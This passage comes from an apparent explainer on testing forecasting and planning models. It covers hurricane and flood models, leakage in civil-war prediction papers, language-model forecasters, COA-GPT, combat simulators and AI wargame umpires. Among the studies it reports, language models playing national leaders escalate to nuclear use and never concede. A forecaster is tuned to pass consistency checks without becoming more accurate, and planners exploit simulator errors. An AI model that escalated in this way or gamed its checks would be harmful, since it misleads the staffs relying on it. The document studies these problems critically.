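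Like a silent trial, live running prevents leakage. Comparing both models on the same storms also takes far fewer cases. Suppose each model's five-day errors have a standard deviation of 150 kilometres, and the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.7. Detecting an average difference of 30 kilometres with 80% probability takes about 120 independent storms if both models forecast every storm. If each model forecast a different set of storms, it would take about 390 storms per model. A difference of 140 kilometres would show up in fewer than ten shared storms. (Forecasts issued every six hours for one storm are much less informative than forecasts for separate storms.)

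Parallel running also shows whether the models make different mistakes. Averaging two equally accurate forecasts reduces the typical error by about 29% if their errors are unrelated, but not at all if their errors are always the same. When Alet and colleagues simulated adding their model to the Hurricane Center's averages of older models, track forecasts improved by an average of 28% and intensity forecasts by 6%. Replacing the older models would have made the longer-range intensity forecasts worse.

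### The flood that overtops a dam

A dam operator could run two flood models side by side in the same way and have hundreds of daily comparisons of river flow after a year. But few of them would help much in judging how well the models predict a flood that could overtop the dam. If such a flood has a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring each year, the chance of seeing one during five years of parallel running is about 0.5%.

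Even if the flood occurred, the average error might hide a disastrous forecast. Suppose the old model is wrong by 10 cubic metres per second on ordinary days and the new one by 9. On the day of the great flood, the only one that threatened the dam, the old model is wrong by 100 and the new one by 1,000. Over ten years of daily forecasts, the new model still has the lower average error, at 9.3 compared with 10.0.

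The operator can look for this weakness before the flood comes. One way, suggested by the cyclone experiment, is to remove the largest floods from the training data, retrain the model and test it on the floods that were removed. If the model fails, its good average results do not extend to larger floods. If it succeeds, the result supports extrapolation only about as far as the gap in size between the remaining floods and the removed ones.

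A weather model can also create plausible extreme events. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, made small changes to the starting conditions for Hurricane Fiona, which had moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In the altered forecast, the storm followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which hit the US East Coast in 2012, and its central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. An operator could use the simulated rain from such storms to check whether its flood model produces sensible results and whether staff would have time to act. The exercise cannot measure accuracy, because the storms also come from a model.

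Zhang and colleagues recommend continuing to run physical models alongside AI models. A dam operator could lower the reservoir whenever either model predicts overtopping. If each model misses 20% of such floods and their misses are unrelated, the two together would miss only 4%. If they always miss the same floods, the second model adds no protection. Zhang and colleagues found that the AI models tended to make mistakes on the same records, possibly because they had trained on the same data. A physical model is therefore probably a better backup for an AI model than a second AI model.

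## Civil war prediction: leaked answers and simple baselines

Political scientists have no equations for the outbreak of a civil war, so their forecasting models depend almost entirely on the historical record. One widely used dataset has 6,363 rows, each covering one country in one year, with inputs such as how rough the terrain is and how much of the economy consists of agricultural exports. A civil war began in only 116 of those country-years, or 1.8%. The effective sample size is probably smaller still, because a country changes little from one year to the next and wars can spread to neighbours.

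### Four papers and a correction

The traditional method is logistic regression, in which each input pushes the estimated risk steadily up or down. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, is more flexible. It can learn, for example, that the risk is high only within a narrow range of incomes. Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues (2016) reported in *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset Data* that a random forest predicted the onset of civil wars more accurately than logistic regression. Colaresi and Mahmood (2017), Wang (2019) and Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019) also reported an advantage for machine learning. All four papers appeared in leading political science journals.

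Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found 12 papers on civil war prediction that had tested their models on held-out data and shared all their code and data. Four contained errors that leaked the answers, and these were the only ones that claimed an advantage for machine learning. An earlier version, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), gives the scores before and after correction. The first three rows below are AUCs and the last is accuracy.

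| Paper | Machine learning, reported | Best logistic regression, reported | Machine learning, corrected | Best logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues | 99.0% | 98.7% | 97.4% | 97.2% |

The corrected results don't show that logistic regression is better. The test in the first row contained only 19 onsets, so the 95% interval for the 0.64 score runs from about 0.50, the score expected from guessing, to 0.78.

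### How the answers got in

Historical records have many gaps, which software can fill with estimates based on similar rows. Muchlinski and colleagues filled the gaps in their training and test data together, using software that had access to the column showing whether a war had begun.

Suppose agricultural exports average 10% of the economy in peaceful years and 20% in years when a war begins, and the figure is missing for one test country. A war began there, so the software fills in a number close to 20%. The random forest then predicts a war because of that number, and the test counts the prediction as correct. In a real forecast, nobody would know yet whether a war would begin, so the software could not fill in the number this way.

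The leak was severe because more than 95% of the values in the test data were missing, and 70 of the 90 inputs had no values. The invented values clustered in narrow bands, with separate bands for war and peace. The leak helped the random forest more than logistic regression, because a random forest can learn such a band, while logistic regression can learn only that the risk rises or falls along the scale.

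Kapoor and Narayanan reproduced the effect with artificial data. Half the cases were wars, and the only input followed a bell curve whose mean was one standard deviation higher for wars. No method can classify more than about 69% of such cases correctly, or about 51% if 95% of the values are missing. But when the researchers filled the gaps in the training and test sets together, measured accuracy rose as they deleted more values.

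Two other papers, one by Colaresi and Mahmood and one by Wang, had the same leak because they reused a dataset in which Muchlinski and colleagues had already filled in the missing values. Kaufman and colleagues' paper had a different leak, because its inputs included the estimated duration of the war and other researchers' counts of wars in progress, which give away the answer. The same kind of leak occurs in medicine, where one model predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it.

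Two of the papers also shuffled the years before dividing the data, so a model could train on 1995 and then "predict" 1985. When Kapoor and Narayanan trained Wang's best model on the years before 1988 and tested it on later ones, its corrected score fell further, from 0.82 to 0.77. The best logistic regression scored 0.80.

Neunhoeffer and Sternberg, in *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong*, had already criticised the 2016 paper for using the same procedure both to choose the model's settings and to estimate its error. The setting that scores best on a test usually does so partly by luck, so its score tends to overstate how well the model will perform on new cases. Muchlinski and colleagues revised their code, but the gap-filling leak remained, and none of the paper's critics had noticed it.

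According to Kapoor and Narayanan, nobody could have found these leaks by reading the papers alone. They propose that researchers answer 21 questions about how they separated their data, why each input is legitimate and whether the test cases match the cases their claim is about. They count 294 affected papers in 17 fields, so the problem extends well beyond civil war prediction.

A buyer could also ask a developer to delete nearly all the inputs from the test rows and rerun the whole procedure. The AUC should fall close to 0.5. If it stays high, the step that fills in missing values is probably leaking answers. This test would not detect a proxy, because the proxy would be deleted along with the other inputs.

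### Repeating last year's answer

Kaufman and colleagues predicted whether a civil war was under way in a given year. Their baseline always predicted peace and was right 86.1% of the time. Kapoor and Narayanan tried a stronger baseline that predicted war if there had been a war the year before and peace otherwise. It was right 97.5% of the time, and none of the corrected models beat it.

That baseline is useless as a warning because it misses every war that breaks out in a country previously at peace. It makes about 165 errors in 6,610 country-years, all in years when a country moved from peace to war or back. A foreign ministry planning evacuations cares mostly about those years.

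Tests of onset measure the right thing, but on very few cases. Blair and Sambanis (2020) tested a model on 15,744 rows with only 11 onsets. Its AUC was 0.85, with a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.95, and Kapoor and Narayanan found no significant difference between the model and four alternatives. Nine of the 12 papers they reviewed compared models without any measure of uncertainty.

### Models that have read the history

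A language model's training data usually includes accounts of how past wars began and ended. If a military staff asks a model to assess Rwanda as it stood in early 1994, a good answer may only reflect what that data contains about the genocide. Developers therefore test language models on events that happened after their training data ends. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answers can still leak.

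The question itself can reveal the answer. One test set of questions settled by January 2024 included "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" Nobody could confirm a "no" until 2036, so the answer had to be "yes". At least 3.8% of the questions in that set and at least 10% in another had this flaw. Testers can avoid it by keeping only questions that would be settled by the time of the test whatever the answer.

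Search engines are another source of leaks, even when the tester restricts results to pages from before a certain date. Websites update old pages without changing the date. One page dated January 2024 mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize that was announced that October. The ranking of results can also reflect later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently displayed the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. An analyst testing a tool on an old crisis might likewise find that the search engine ranks the decisive incident first. Using a simple word-matching program to search a fixed archive of reliably dated articles avoids most of these leaks but finds less information.

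A model's official training cutoff is also unreliable. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, it was October 2023. When asked about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year, the model generated the answer that there was no public record of one. When the prompt gave November as the cutoff, the model generated the correct date, November 15. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that this could have been a guess, because the press was already discussing a visit by October. They recommend leaving a gap of several months after the official cutoff or using only events after the model's release.

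### Waiting, old text and disguises

Forecasting events that haven't happened yet is the safest test, but new wars are rare. One dataset in Kapoor and Narayanan's review has 79 onsets from 2001 to 2018 in about 169 countries, or between four and five a year. Suppose a tool lists each year the ten countries where a new war is most likely. A random list would catch about 6% of onsets, so a tool that caught half of them would probably be distinguishable from a random list within two years. But a simple rule based on recent fighting might catch 30%. Showing that the tool is better than this rule would take about 44 onsets, or ten years, and the developer would have replaced the model many times by then.

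If a model were trained only on text from before 1990, every later war could be used to test it. But a single misdated archive or revised encyclopedia in the training data could reveal later events. Much less text is available from before 1990, so the model would also probably be weaker than a current one. Its score would be evidence about the general approach, but only indirect evidence about the tool the staff wants to use.

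Testers can also disguise old cases by changing names, dates and places, but this is difficult to do well. If a president dies when his plane is shot down while his government is negotiating with rebels, a model may recognise Rwanda whatever the country is called. If the tester leaves out the plane, the model loses evidence that analysts had at the time. Testers can check the disguise by asking the model to identify the case. A correct answer shows that the disguise failed, though a model that answers wrongly may still have relied on memory in making its prediction.

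### Consistency checks

Some errors are visible before the outcome is known. Suppose a tool gives these probabilities for one country:

- A civil war begins within six months: 30%
- No civil war begins within six months: 80%
- A civil war begins within twelve months: 20%

The first two should add up to 100%, but they add up to 110%. The third can't be lower than the first, because any war that begins within six months also begins within twelve.

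If the tool traded at its own probabilities, anyone could make money from the second mistake by buying a ticket for 20 cents that pays $1 if a war begins within twelve months, and selling one for 30 cents that pays $1 if a war begins within six. They would keep the ten-cent difference whatever happened. If a war began in the first six months, the two payments would cancel out. If it began in the next six, they would also gain $1, and if there were no war, neither ticket would pay.

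*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) used the guaranteed profit from such trades to measure inconsistency. It applied ten rules to forecasters built on eight language models and compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score. In the table, a correlation near 1 means the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions based on news |
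|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| An event is no likelier than something it implies | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The rule about longer and shorter windows is an example of the second row. The third row was the most informative. If a coup has a 20% chance, and war would follow a coup half the time, then the chance of a coup followed by war must be 10%. A forecaster probably needs a fairly coherent picture of the country to give consistent answers when it answers the three questions separately.

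The combined score predicted accuracy only slightly better than a test of general knowledge, which had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. Stronger models tend to be better at both consistency and forecasting, so some of the correlation may say little about consistency itself. The checks did expose many errors. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of 2024, broke the first rule in 58% of the pairs from forecasting sites and the second in 27%. (An error counted if it was at least as bad as giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%.)

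A consistent forecaster can still be badly wrong. Suppose wars begin in two of 100 countries. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question about them passes the first two rules but has a Brier score of 0.25, while the 2% base rate scores about 0.02. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues also built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to satisfy particular rules, which made it more consistent on those rules but not reliably more accurate. A staff should therefore keep its own checks secret from the vendor and give a pass much less weight than a failure.

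### Live forecasts in 2026

The strongest simple baseline for conflict models is usually recent fighting in the same area. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) quotes results from VIEWS, an academic early-warning system. Its basic model had an AUC of 0.63. Adding conflict history raised this to 0.89, and the full system reached 0.95, so conflict history accounted for about four-fifths of the improvement.

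VIEWS has also organised live competitions. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) describes one in which 13 teams forecast the number of deaths in armed conflict and the uncertainty around it. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), teams had to submit by late June 2024 for the twelve months starting that July, and scoring began as the death counts arrived. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted* reports that in an earlier competition, the pooled entries forecast the true future significantly better than the average entry did. This is a good reason to combine models, although the average entry is easier to beat than the best entry or a simple rule.

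*What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) tests language models on the same problem, using 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine. The model must predict whether deaths over the next 14 days will exceed 130% of the recent two-week level, which happened in 21% of cases. Always answering "no" is right 79% of the time, and a constant forecast of 21% has a Brier score of 0.166. Each country's 62 cases span little more than two years, and each case includes 60 days of evidence, so consecutive cases from the same country share much of it.

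Language models have quickly become better at forecasting general questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested them on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The best models beat the crowd but were significantly worse than superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. By mid-2026 the gap had nearly closed on ForecastBench, a continuing test on questions whose answers are still unknown. Its main score, the Brier Index, is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50. Lightning Rod, a company that competes in the test, reports scores of 69.3 for the superforecasters and 67.7 for its own model in *AI reaches human superforecaster range*.

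According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically level with the superforecasters overall and ahead of them on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute, which runs the test, says the main weakness is that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so comparing them with today's systems relies on statistical adjustments for differences between the questions.

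The human sample was also small. *The copier line* (2026) calculates that the superforecasters' market score of 75.6 is based on 57 questions. If their Brier scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% interval would run from about 69 to 86. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, reports another objection in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, that with new systems entering every two weeks, one would eventually pass the human score by chance. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026. In a separate series of tournaments on Metaculus, professional forecasters were still ahead of the bots, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

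### From ordinary questions to a surprise war

Some forecasting skills, such as finding a sensible base rate and not overreacting to one news story, should carry over to strategic questions. But ForecastBench results suggest that skill transfers imperfectly even between types of ordinary questions. AI systems matched superforecasters in May 2026 on questions generated from databases, where looking up figures helps. An AI system matched them only later on market questions, which more often concern one-off events.

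Market questions also come with a public price that a model can copy. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from Vaticinus Research, estimates that language models added almost no information to that price, while superforecasters added far more. The estimate for superforecasters is uncertain because it comes from a single round. If the finding is right, scores on market questions exaggerate how well a model would do on a question with no market price, such as a staff's confidential question about a neighbour's mobilisation.

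Average scores also give little weight to rare events. Paleka, Goel and colleagues imagine a test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips has a Brier score of 0.125. A second forecaster, who knows nothing about the rare events but lowers the Brier score on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15, scores about 0.10 overall and ranks higher. A military staff worried about a surprise attack would prefer the first forecaster.

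The staff should therefore score rare events separately, against their base rate. Because wars are so rare, they could also ask the tool to forecast steps that often precede war, such as mobilisations, border closures and broken ceasefires. A few hundred such forecasts might accumulate in a year. Scoring them would show whether the tool can predict these steps, but not how often the steps lead to war, much as the shuttle's flight record provided more evidence about O-ring erosion than about the loss of a shuttle. Simulated crises can supply more examples of escalation from these steps to war, although people or software decide how the simulations end.

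## Combat simulators and wargames: testing plans without a war

A military staff usually drafts several plans, or courses of action, for a mission and then chooses one. Each plan sets out where the units go and what they do there. The staff cannot fight the same battle twice to compare two plans, so it uses combat simulators and wargames instead. A combat simulator is a computer model that moves the units, works out who hits whom and reports the losses. In a wargame, people make decisions for each side, and rules or an umpire determine the results. Both can produce hundreds of outcomes quickly, but the outcomes come from the rules rather than from a battle.

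### How COA-GPT drafts a plan

Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, describe a planning assistant from the US Army Research Laboratory. It uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo without any further training:

1. A standing prompt lists the orders the model may give and summarises some military doctrine, such as the types of attack and defence.
2. The staff adds the mission, a description of the terrain, and the type and position of every unit. One version also accepts a map image.
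3. The model returns a plan with one order for each friendly unit. The unit either moves to a point and fights whatever it meets, or attacks a particular enemy unit.
4. Software draws the plan on a map. The commander asks for changes in plain language, and the model revises it.

The first draft takes seconds, and the whole exchange takes a few minutes.

The researchers tested the plans in a modified version of the strategy game *StarCraft II*. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The game's Siege Tanks, with adjusted range, speed, damage and health, represented Abrams tanks. The enemy's ground units moved to fixed defensive positions and fired at anything within range, while its aircraft flew a fixed patrol.

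A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and for each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 for each friendly unit that was destroyed or retreated across a bridge. Even without human feedback, the text version of COA-GPT scored higher on average than earlier AI systems that had learned the scenario by trial and error, one of them across 112,000 simulated battles. The best version, which used human feedback, scored 3.4% below a human expert.

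### What the score measures

Each version's average came from 50 runs, ten for each of five plans. The game has little randomness, so repeating a plan adds little information, and the effective sample size is close to five. All five plans also faced the same enemy on the same map.

The human feedback consisted of the same two instructions every time. The first sent both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The second sent the scout to a named bridge and split most of the other units into two groups to attack the enemy artillery. Together, these instructions make up a large part of a plan, so the final score reflects the instructor's ideas as well as the model's.

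COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods. One likely reason is that its units followed a single order for the whole battle, while the human expert and the other AI systems could give new orders throughout. The total score can hide such losses, because losing a friendly unit subtracts as many points as destroying an enemy unit adds. A plan that got all 16 units across and destroyed all 17 enemy units but lost eight of its own would score 250, the same as a plan that got 12 across, destroyed 13 and lost none. Most commanders would prefer one of these plans to the other. The published rules also list no points for seizing the objective.

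In July 2026 the Army took COA-GPT to Fort Irwin, California, for its largest field experiment. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) explains that leaders could now convey their intentions by drawing on a shared map. The aim was to cut planning from hours or days to seconds. The announcement, published midway through the experiment, did not include measurements of the plans' quality. A field trial can show whether a staff can use the tool and how much time it saves. To learn whether the plans are better, assessors would have to compare them with plans made by hand. They could also use a benchmark such as *MA-Bench* (2026), which measures operational planning in language models.

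### Lanchester's square law

A simulator would deserve more trust if it could reproduce real battles. Many combat models calculate losses with equations named after the English engineer Frederick Lanchester. In his square law, each side's loss rate is proportional to the other side's strength:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -bB, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -aA$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the numbers of troops, and $a$ and $b$ are the rates at which one soldier on each side puts enemies out of action. It follows that $aA^2 - bB^2$ stays the same throughout the battle, so doubling an army's numbers helps as much as making each soldier four times as effective.

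Suppose 1,000 troops fight 800, and each soldier on the smaller side is 1.5 times as effective. With $a = 1$ and $b = 1.5$,

$$1{,}000^2 - 1.5\times 800^2 = 40{,}000 = 200^2$$

and the larger side wins with 200 survivors. If the smaller side's soldiers are 1.6 times as effective, the smaller side wins with about 122. The tipping point is 1.5625, so a staff would have to know the two armies' relative effectiveness to within a few percent to predict the winner.

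The choice of law can also change the predicted winner. In the linear law, losses are proportional to the product of the two strengths, which suits armies firing into an area without aiming at individuals. The quantity $aA - bB$ then stays constant. If the smaller side is 1.5 times as effective, it wins with 133 survivors under the linear law but loses under the square law.

### Two campaigns, no clear law

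Historical data could in principle show which law is right, but records of both sides' strength over time are very rare, so researchers have seldom checked these models against history (Bracken, 1995, *Lanchester models of the ardennes campaign*). Bracken fitted four versions of the models to data from 33 days of the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) reanalysed the campaign with air sorties included and found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted.

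Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, added Kursk, the 1943 tank battle between Germany and the Soviet Union. No version of the equations with constant effectiveness fitted very well. Many versions fitted about equally well, which explains why earlier studies of the Ardennes had disagreed about the best one. Lucas and Turkes conclude that the choice of basic law doesn't matter, because with the right coefficients all the laws give about the same result.

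That is true for reproducing these battles, but a planner wants to know what would happen if something changed. Suppose two armies of 1,000 each lose ten soldiers a day, which both laws can reproduce. If one army doubled to 2,000, under the square law its losses would stay at ten a day while the enemy's rose to 20. Under the linear law, both sides would lose 20 a day. Records of evenly matched fighting can't show which forecast is right.

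*The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations* (2004) attributes the lack of consensus to a shortage of detailed data. The many daily rows that are available come from only two campaigns. *Fitting Heterogeneous Lanchester Models on the Kursk Campaign* (2019) models tank losses from artillery as well as from enemy tanks, which is more realistic but requires estimating more coefficients from the same battle.

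Larger simulators have had few such tests. The Dupuy Institute, which compiles databases of battles, reports that the US Army's Center for Army Analysis used the Ardennes data in a validation effort, but that nobody used the Kursk data for one. Simulators that calculate individual shots don't need Lanchester's equations, and engineers can check a gun's accuracy on a firing range. But they can't use a firing range to measure when frightened soldiers will stop advancing. A top validation score on NASA's credibility scale requires agreement with data from the real system, so accurate weapons data alone would not earn such a simulator that score.

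### Plans that exploit the simulator

A simulator can be accurate about almost every plan and still be wrong about the one that scores best. Suppose a staff has 1,000 candidate plans, and ten of them send tanks across a marsh that the simulator wrongly treats as firm ground. The simulator gives these ten a 95% chance of success, although the true chance is 10%. It is right about the other 990, the best of which has a 70% chance. A planner that picks the highest-scoring plan will always pick one of the ten flawed ones, but a check of 50 plans chosen at random would have about a 60% chance of finding none of them.

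COA-GPT never practised in the simulator, so it had little opportunity to exploit errors like this. Systems that trained on thousands of simulated battles had much more opportunity to do so. The same risk would arise if developers had COA-GPT generate thousands of plans and kept only the highest-scoring ones.

A plan can easily exploit an enemy that never adapts. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *IFPV* that scripted opponents can make tests of plans one-sided. They built an opponent that predicts where the most important attacking units will go and shifts its defences to meet them. It scored 31.8% higher than a rule-based opponent on their measure of how far the enemy suppressed the attack. The new opponent makes the test harder, but it runs in the same simulator, so it won't expose errors in how the simulator models weapons or terrain.

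Varying the assumptions can expose other weaknesses. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* describes a trial at the US Army's staff college in which a language model acted as umpire. Three friendly companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The model estimated that the friendly force would keep 75% of its combat power, which the officers thought too optimistic. They found that the estimate assumed fully effective air and artillery support, so they reran the turn with weaker support:

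| | Effective artillery | Marginal artillery |
|---|---|---|
| Effective air support | 75% | 65% |
| Marginal air support | 70% | 55% |

This showed only that the estimates moved in a sensible direction. Nobody knows the true losses, so it could not prove the model's original logic sound, although the article says it did. But the officers did learn that they disagreed with the model because they had made an unstated assumption about air and artillery support.

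Such a table can also help a staff choose between plans. Suppose one plan has a 90% chance of success with good air support and 30% without it, while another has 75% and 65%. The first plan is better only if the chance of losing air support is below 30%. The staff still has to estimate that chance, but that is easier than judging which plan is better overall.

A second simulator helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. The staff should keep it out of the planner's training, since a planner tuned against both could exploit the errors they share. Two simulators may share many errors if they use the same loss equations or the same assumptions about enemy behaviour.

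### Language models as players

Researchers have also used language models to play national leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. In each simulation, one model played eight countries over 14 days. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly and sometimes as far as using nuclear weapons. These models are now obsolete, but the paper prompted much of the later work.

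Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with a small model, Mistral 7B. Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. Removing nearly all the randomness from the model's output lowered the average score from 6.37 to 3.33. Requiring the model to write about ways to de-escalate before acting lowered it to 2.76.

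Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their results show that users can reduce escalation with little effort, at least in this model. But the experiment, as they acknowledge, did not measure whether the countries achieved their other objectives, so a country that gave up everything at the first threat could get an excellent score.

Judging whether a model is too aggressive requires a human baseline. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same US-China crisis to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to three versions of GPT. GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the experts in how often it chose 16 of the 21 possible actions. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. But with 48 human teams and 80 simulated games, the study could reliably detect only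 differences of around 25 percentage points or more for an action that half the teams chose.

Counting all actions equally also hides the dangerous ones. GPT-3.5 matched the experts most often, but it was more likely than the newer models to fire on Chinese vessels. The models also failed to represent different kinds of people. Telling them that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their choices.

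### Nuclear crises in 2026

Tests of newer models have not settled the question. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. The models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

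Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, all six wins would fall in the deadline games about 3% of the time. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the difference.

The rules produced some of the most alarming results. A model's action reached all-out nuclear war three times, but a model chose that level only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme nuclear action, and a rule that simulates accidents raised it to the maximum.

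Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models for single decisions instead. In the 76 escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, although they recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers. Part of the contrast with Payne's results arises because his games lasted roughly 16 turns on average, and a 2% chance per turn adds up to about 28% over 16 turns. The rest could come from differences in the models, the scenarios or the choice of actions.

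The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Nuclear options made up 31% of answers when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. This difference may partly reflect real differences in policy, so it isn't necessarily bias. The study had no human answers for comparison, but a staff officer who asks such a question once can't assume the model would give the same answer again.

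*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested the effect of language in a game where only one country has nuclear weapons and launching them wins immediately. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Because the rules reward a launch, the strike rate is weak evidence of how a model would advise a government facing retaliation. The difference between languages is still worrying because the situation was the same in both.

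### How much depends on the umpire

An AI umpire can produce a coherent narrative while breaking the rules of the wargame. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports on a trial in Norway that November. When AI ran an entire wargame by itself, the narrative was coherent, but the AI made critical procedural errors. When people and AI played together, the AI taught the rules well but applied them less accurately. Giving it the rules in a more structured format significantly improved its accuracy.

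Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured how much rulings depend on the umpire. He took 378 player actions from nine games about an AI security incident, kept the original dice rolls, and asked AI umpires to rule on the actions again. In one case, a player claimed a 60% chance of success and rolled a 10 on a 20-sided die. The rulebook required a 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, free to set its own target, required a 12 and added nothing, so the action failed.

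Running the same umpire again changed 3% to 6% of outcomes when umpires could only adjust a target from the rulebook, and 14% to 16% when they set the target themselves. If a plan's success depends on five independent rulings, the chance that at least one will change on a second run is 56% if each has a 15% chance of changing, and 23% if each has a 5% chance.

Averages can conceal these changes. A panel of four AI umpires reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but the total number of successes rose by only eight. Disagreement within the panel didn't help predict the reversals, since outcomes were about equally likely to change whether the members' judgments were close together or far apart. The stricter method is more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate, because a mistake in the rulebook would produce the same wrong answer every time, and Epstein had no correct rulings to compare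 with.

### Wargames as a way to find assumptions

Many wargamers would say that these tests measure the wrong thing, because a wargame is meant to expose options and assumptions, not to predict. Epstein cites the wargaming specialist Stephen Downes-Martin, who considers it a basic mistake to treat the players' decisions as the main product of a game, since the reasoning behind them is more valuable. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) similarly recommends games between language models for generating hypotheses, but not as a replacement for historical analysis or experiments with people.

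Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* reports that in a November 2025 wargame, two groups of officers using an AI umpire completed nine turns in under three hours, while groups working by hand completed two at most. In the sixth turn, the AI identified a fuel shortage at a staging base that the supply planners had missed. A logistics officer can check such a warning against fuel stocks and consumption rates, so it can be useful even if the simulated battle is unrealistic.

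The same defence doesn't justify using the game to rank plans. The officers had to correct the AI's optimistic estimates of losses and make enemy missiles more lethal. The article also treats the nine turns as equivalent to 900 because each included hundreds of simulated repetitions, but those repetitions share the same assumptions.

AI can also make a staff consider fewer options. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a game at the US Army War College in which a team asked an AI system for a plan early on. The plan ignored resource limits. The players noticed this after half an hour, but one still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." In another exercise, about a Chinese cyberattack, neither the students nor the AI brought up Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal.

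An army could test the defenders' claim by having some teams plan with AI and others without it. Graders who did not know which teams had used AI would count the workable options and the real problems each team found. If teams found four such items on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, about 36 teams in each group would be enough to reliably detect an improvement of one item.

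## Military staff planning: expert graders and wartime errors

Before a staff can compare plans, it has to work out what problem the plans should solve. US military doctrine calls this step mission analysis. The staff reads its orders and the intelligence, then writes a brief that lists its tasks, the limits on its actions, the known facts, its assumptions and what the commander still needs to find out.

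No simulator can show whether such a brief is right, so *MA-Bench*, a benchmark from the AI company Scale AI and a partner firm, relies on expert judgement. The Watson concordance studies also used expert judgement, but measured only whether doctors had chosen the same treatment as Watson. For *MA-Bench*, experts list in advance the points a good brief should contain, and a grader checks for each one.

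### Ten invented crises

Each of the ten scenarios is an invented crisis involving real countries, described in ten to twelve documents like those a staff would receive. In one, Russia and China veto a United Nations force that would protect Cuban civilians. The US president declares a no-fly zone over the Cuban coast, and the staff must also prepare plans for regime change in case the president orders it. Some reports are unconfirmed, and some figures contradict one another. The model reads all the documents at once and writes a brief of up to 3,000 words.

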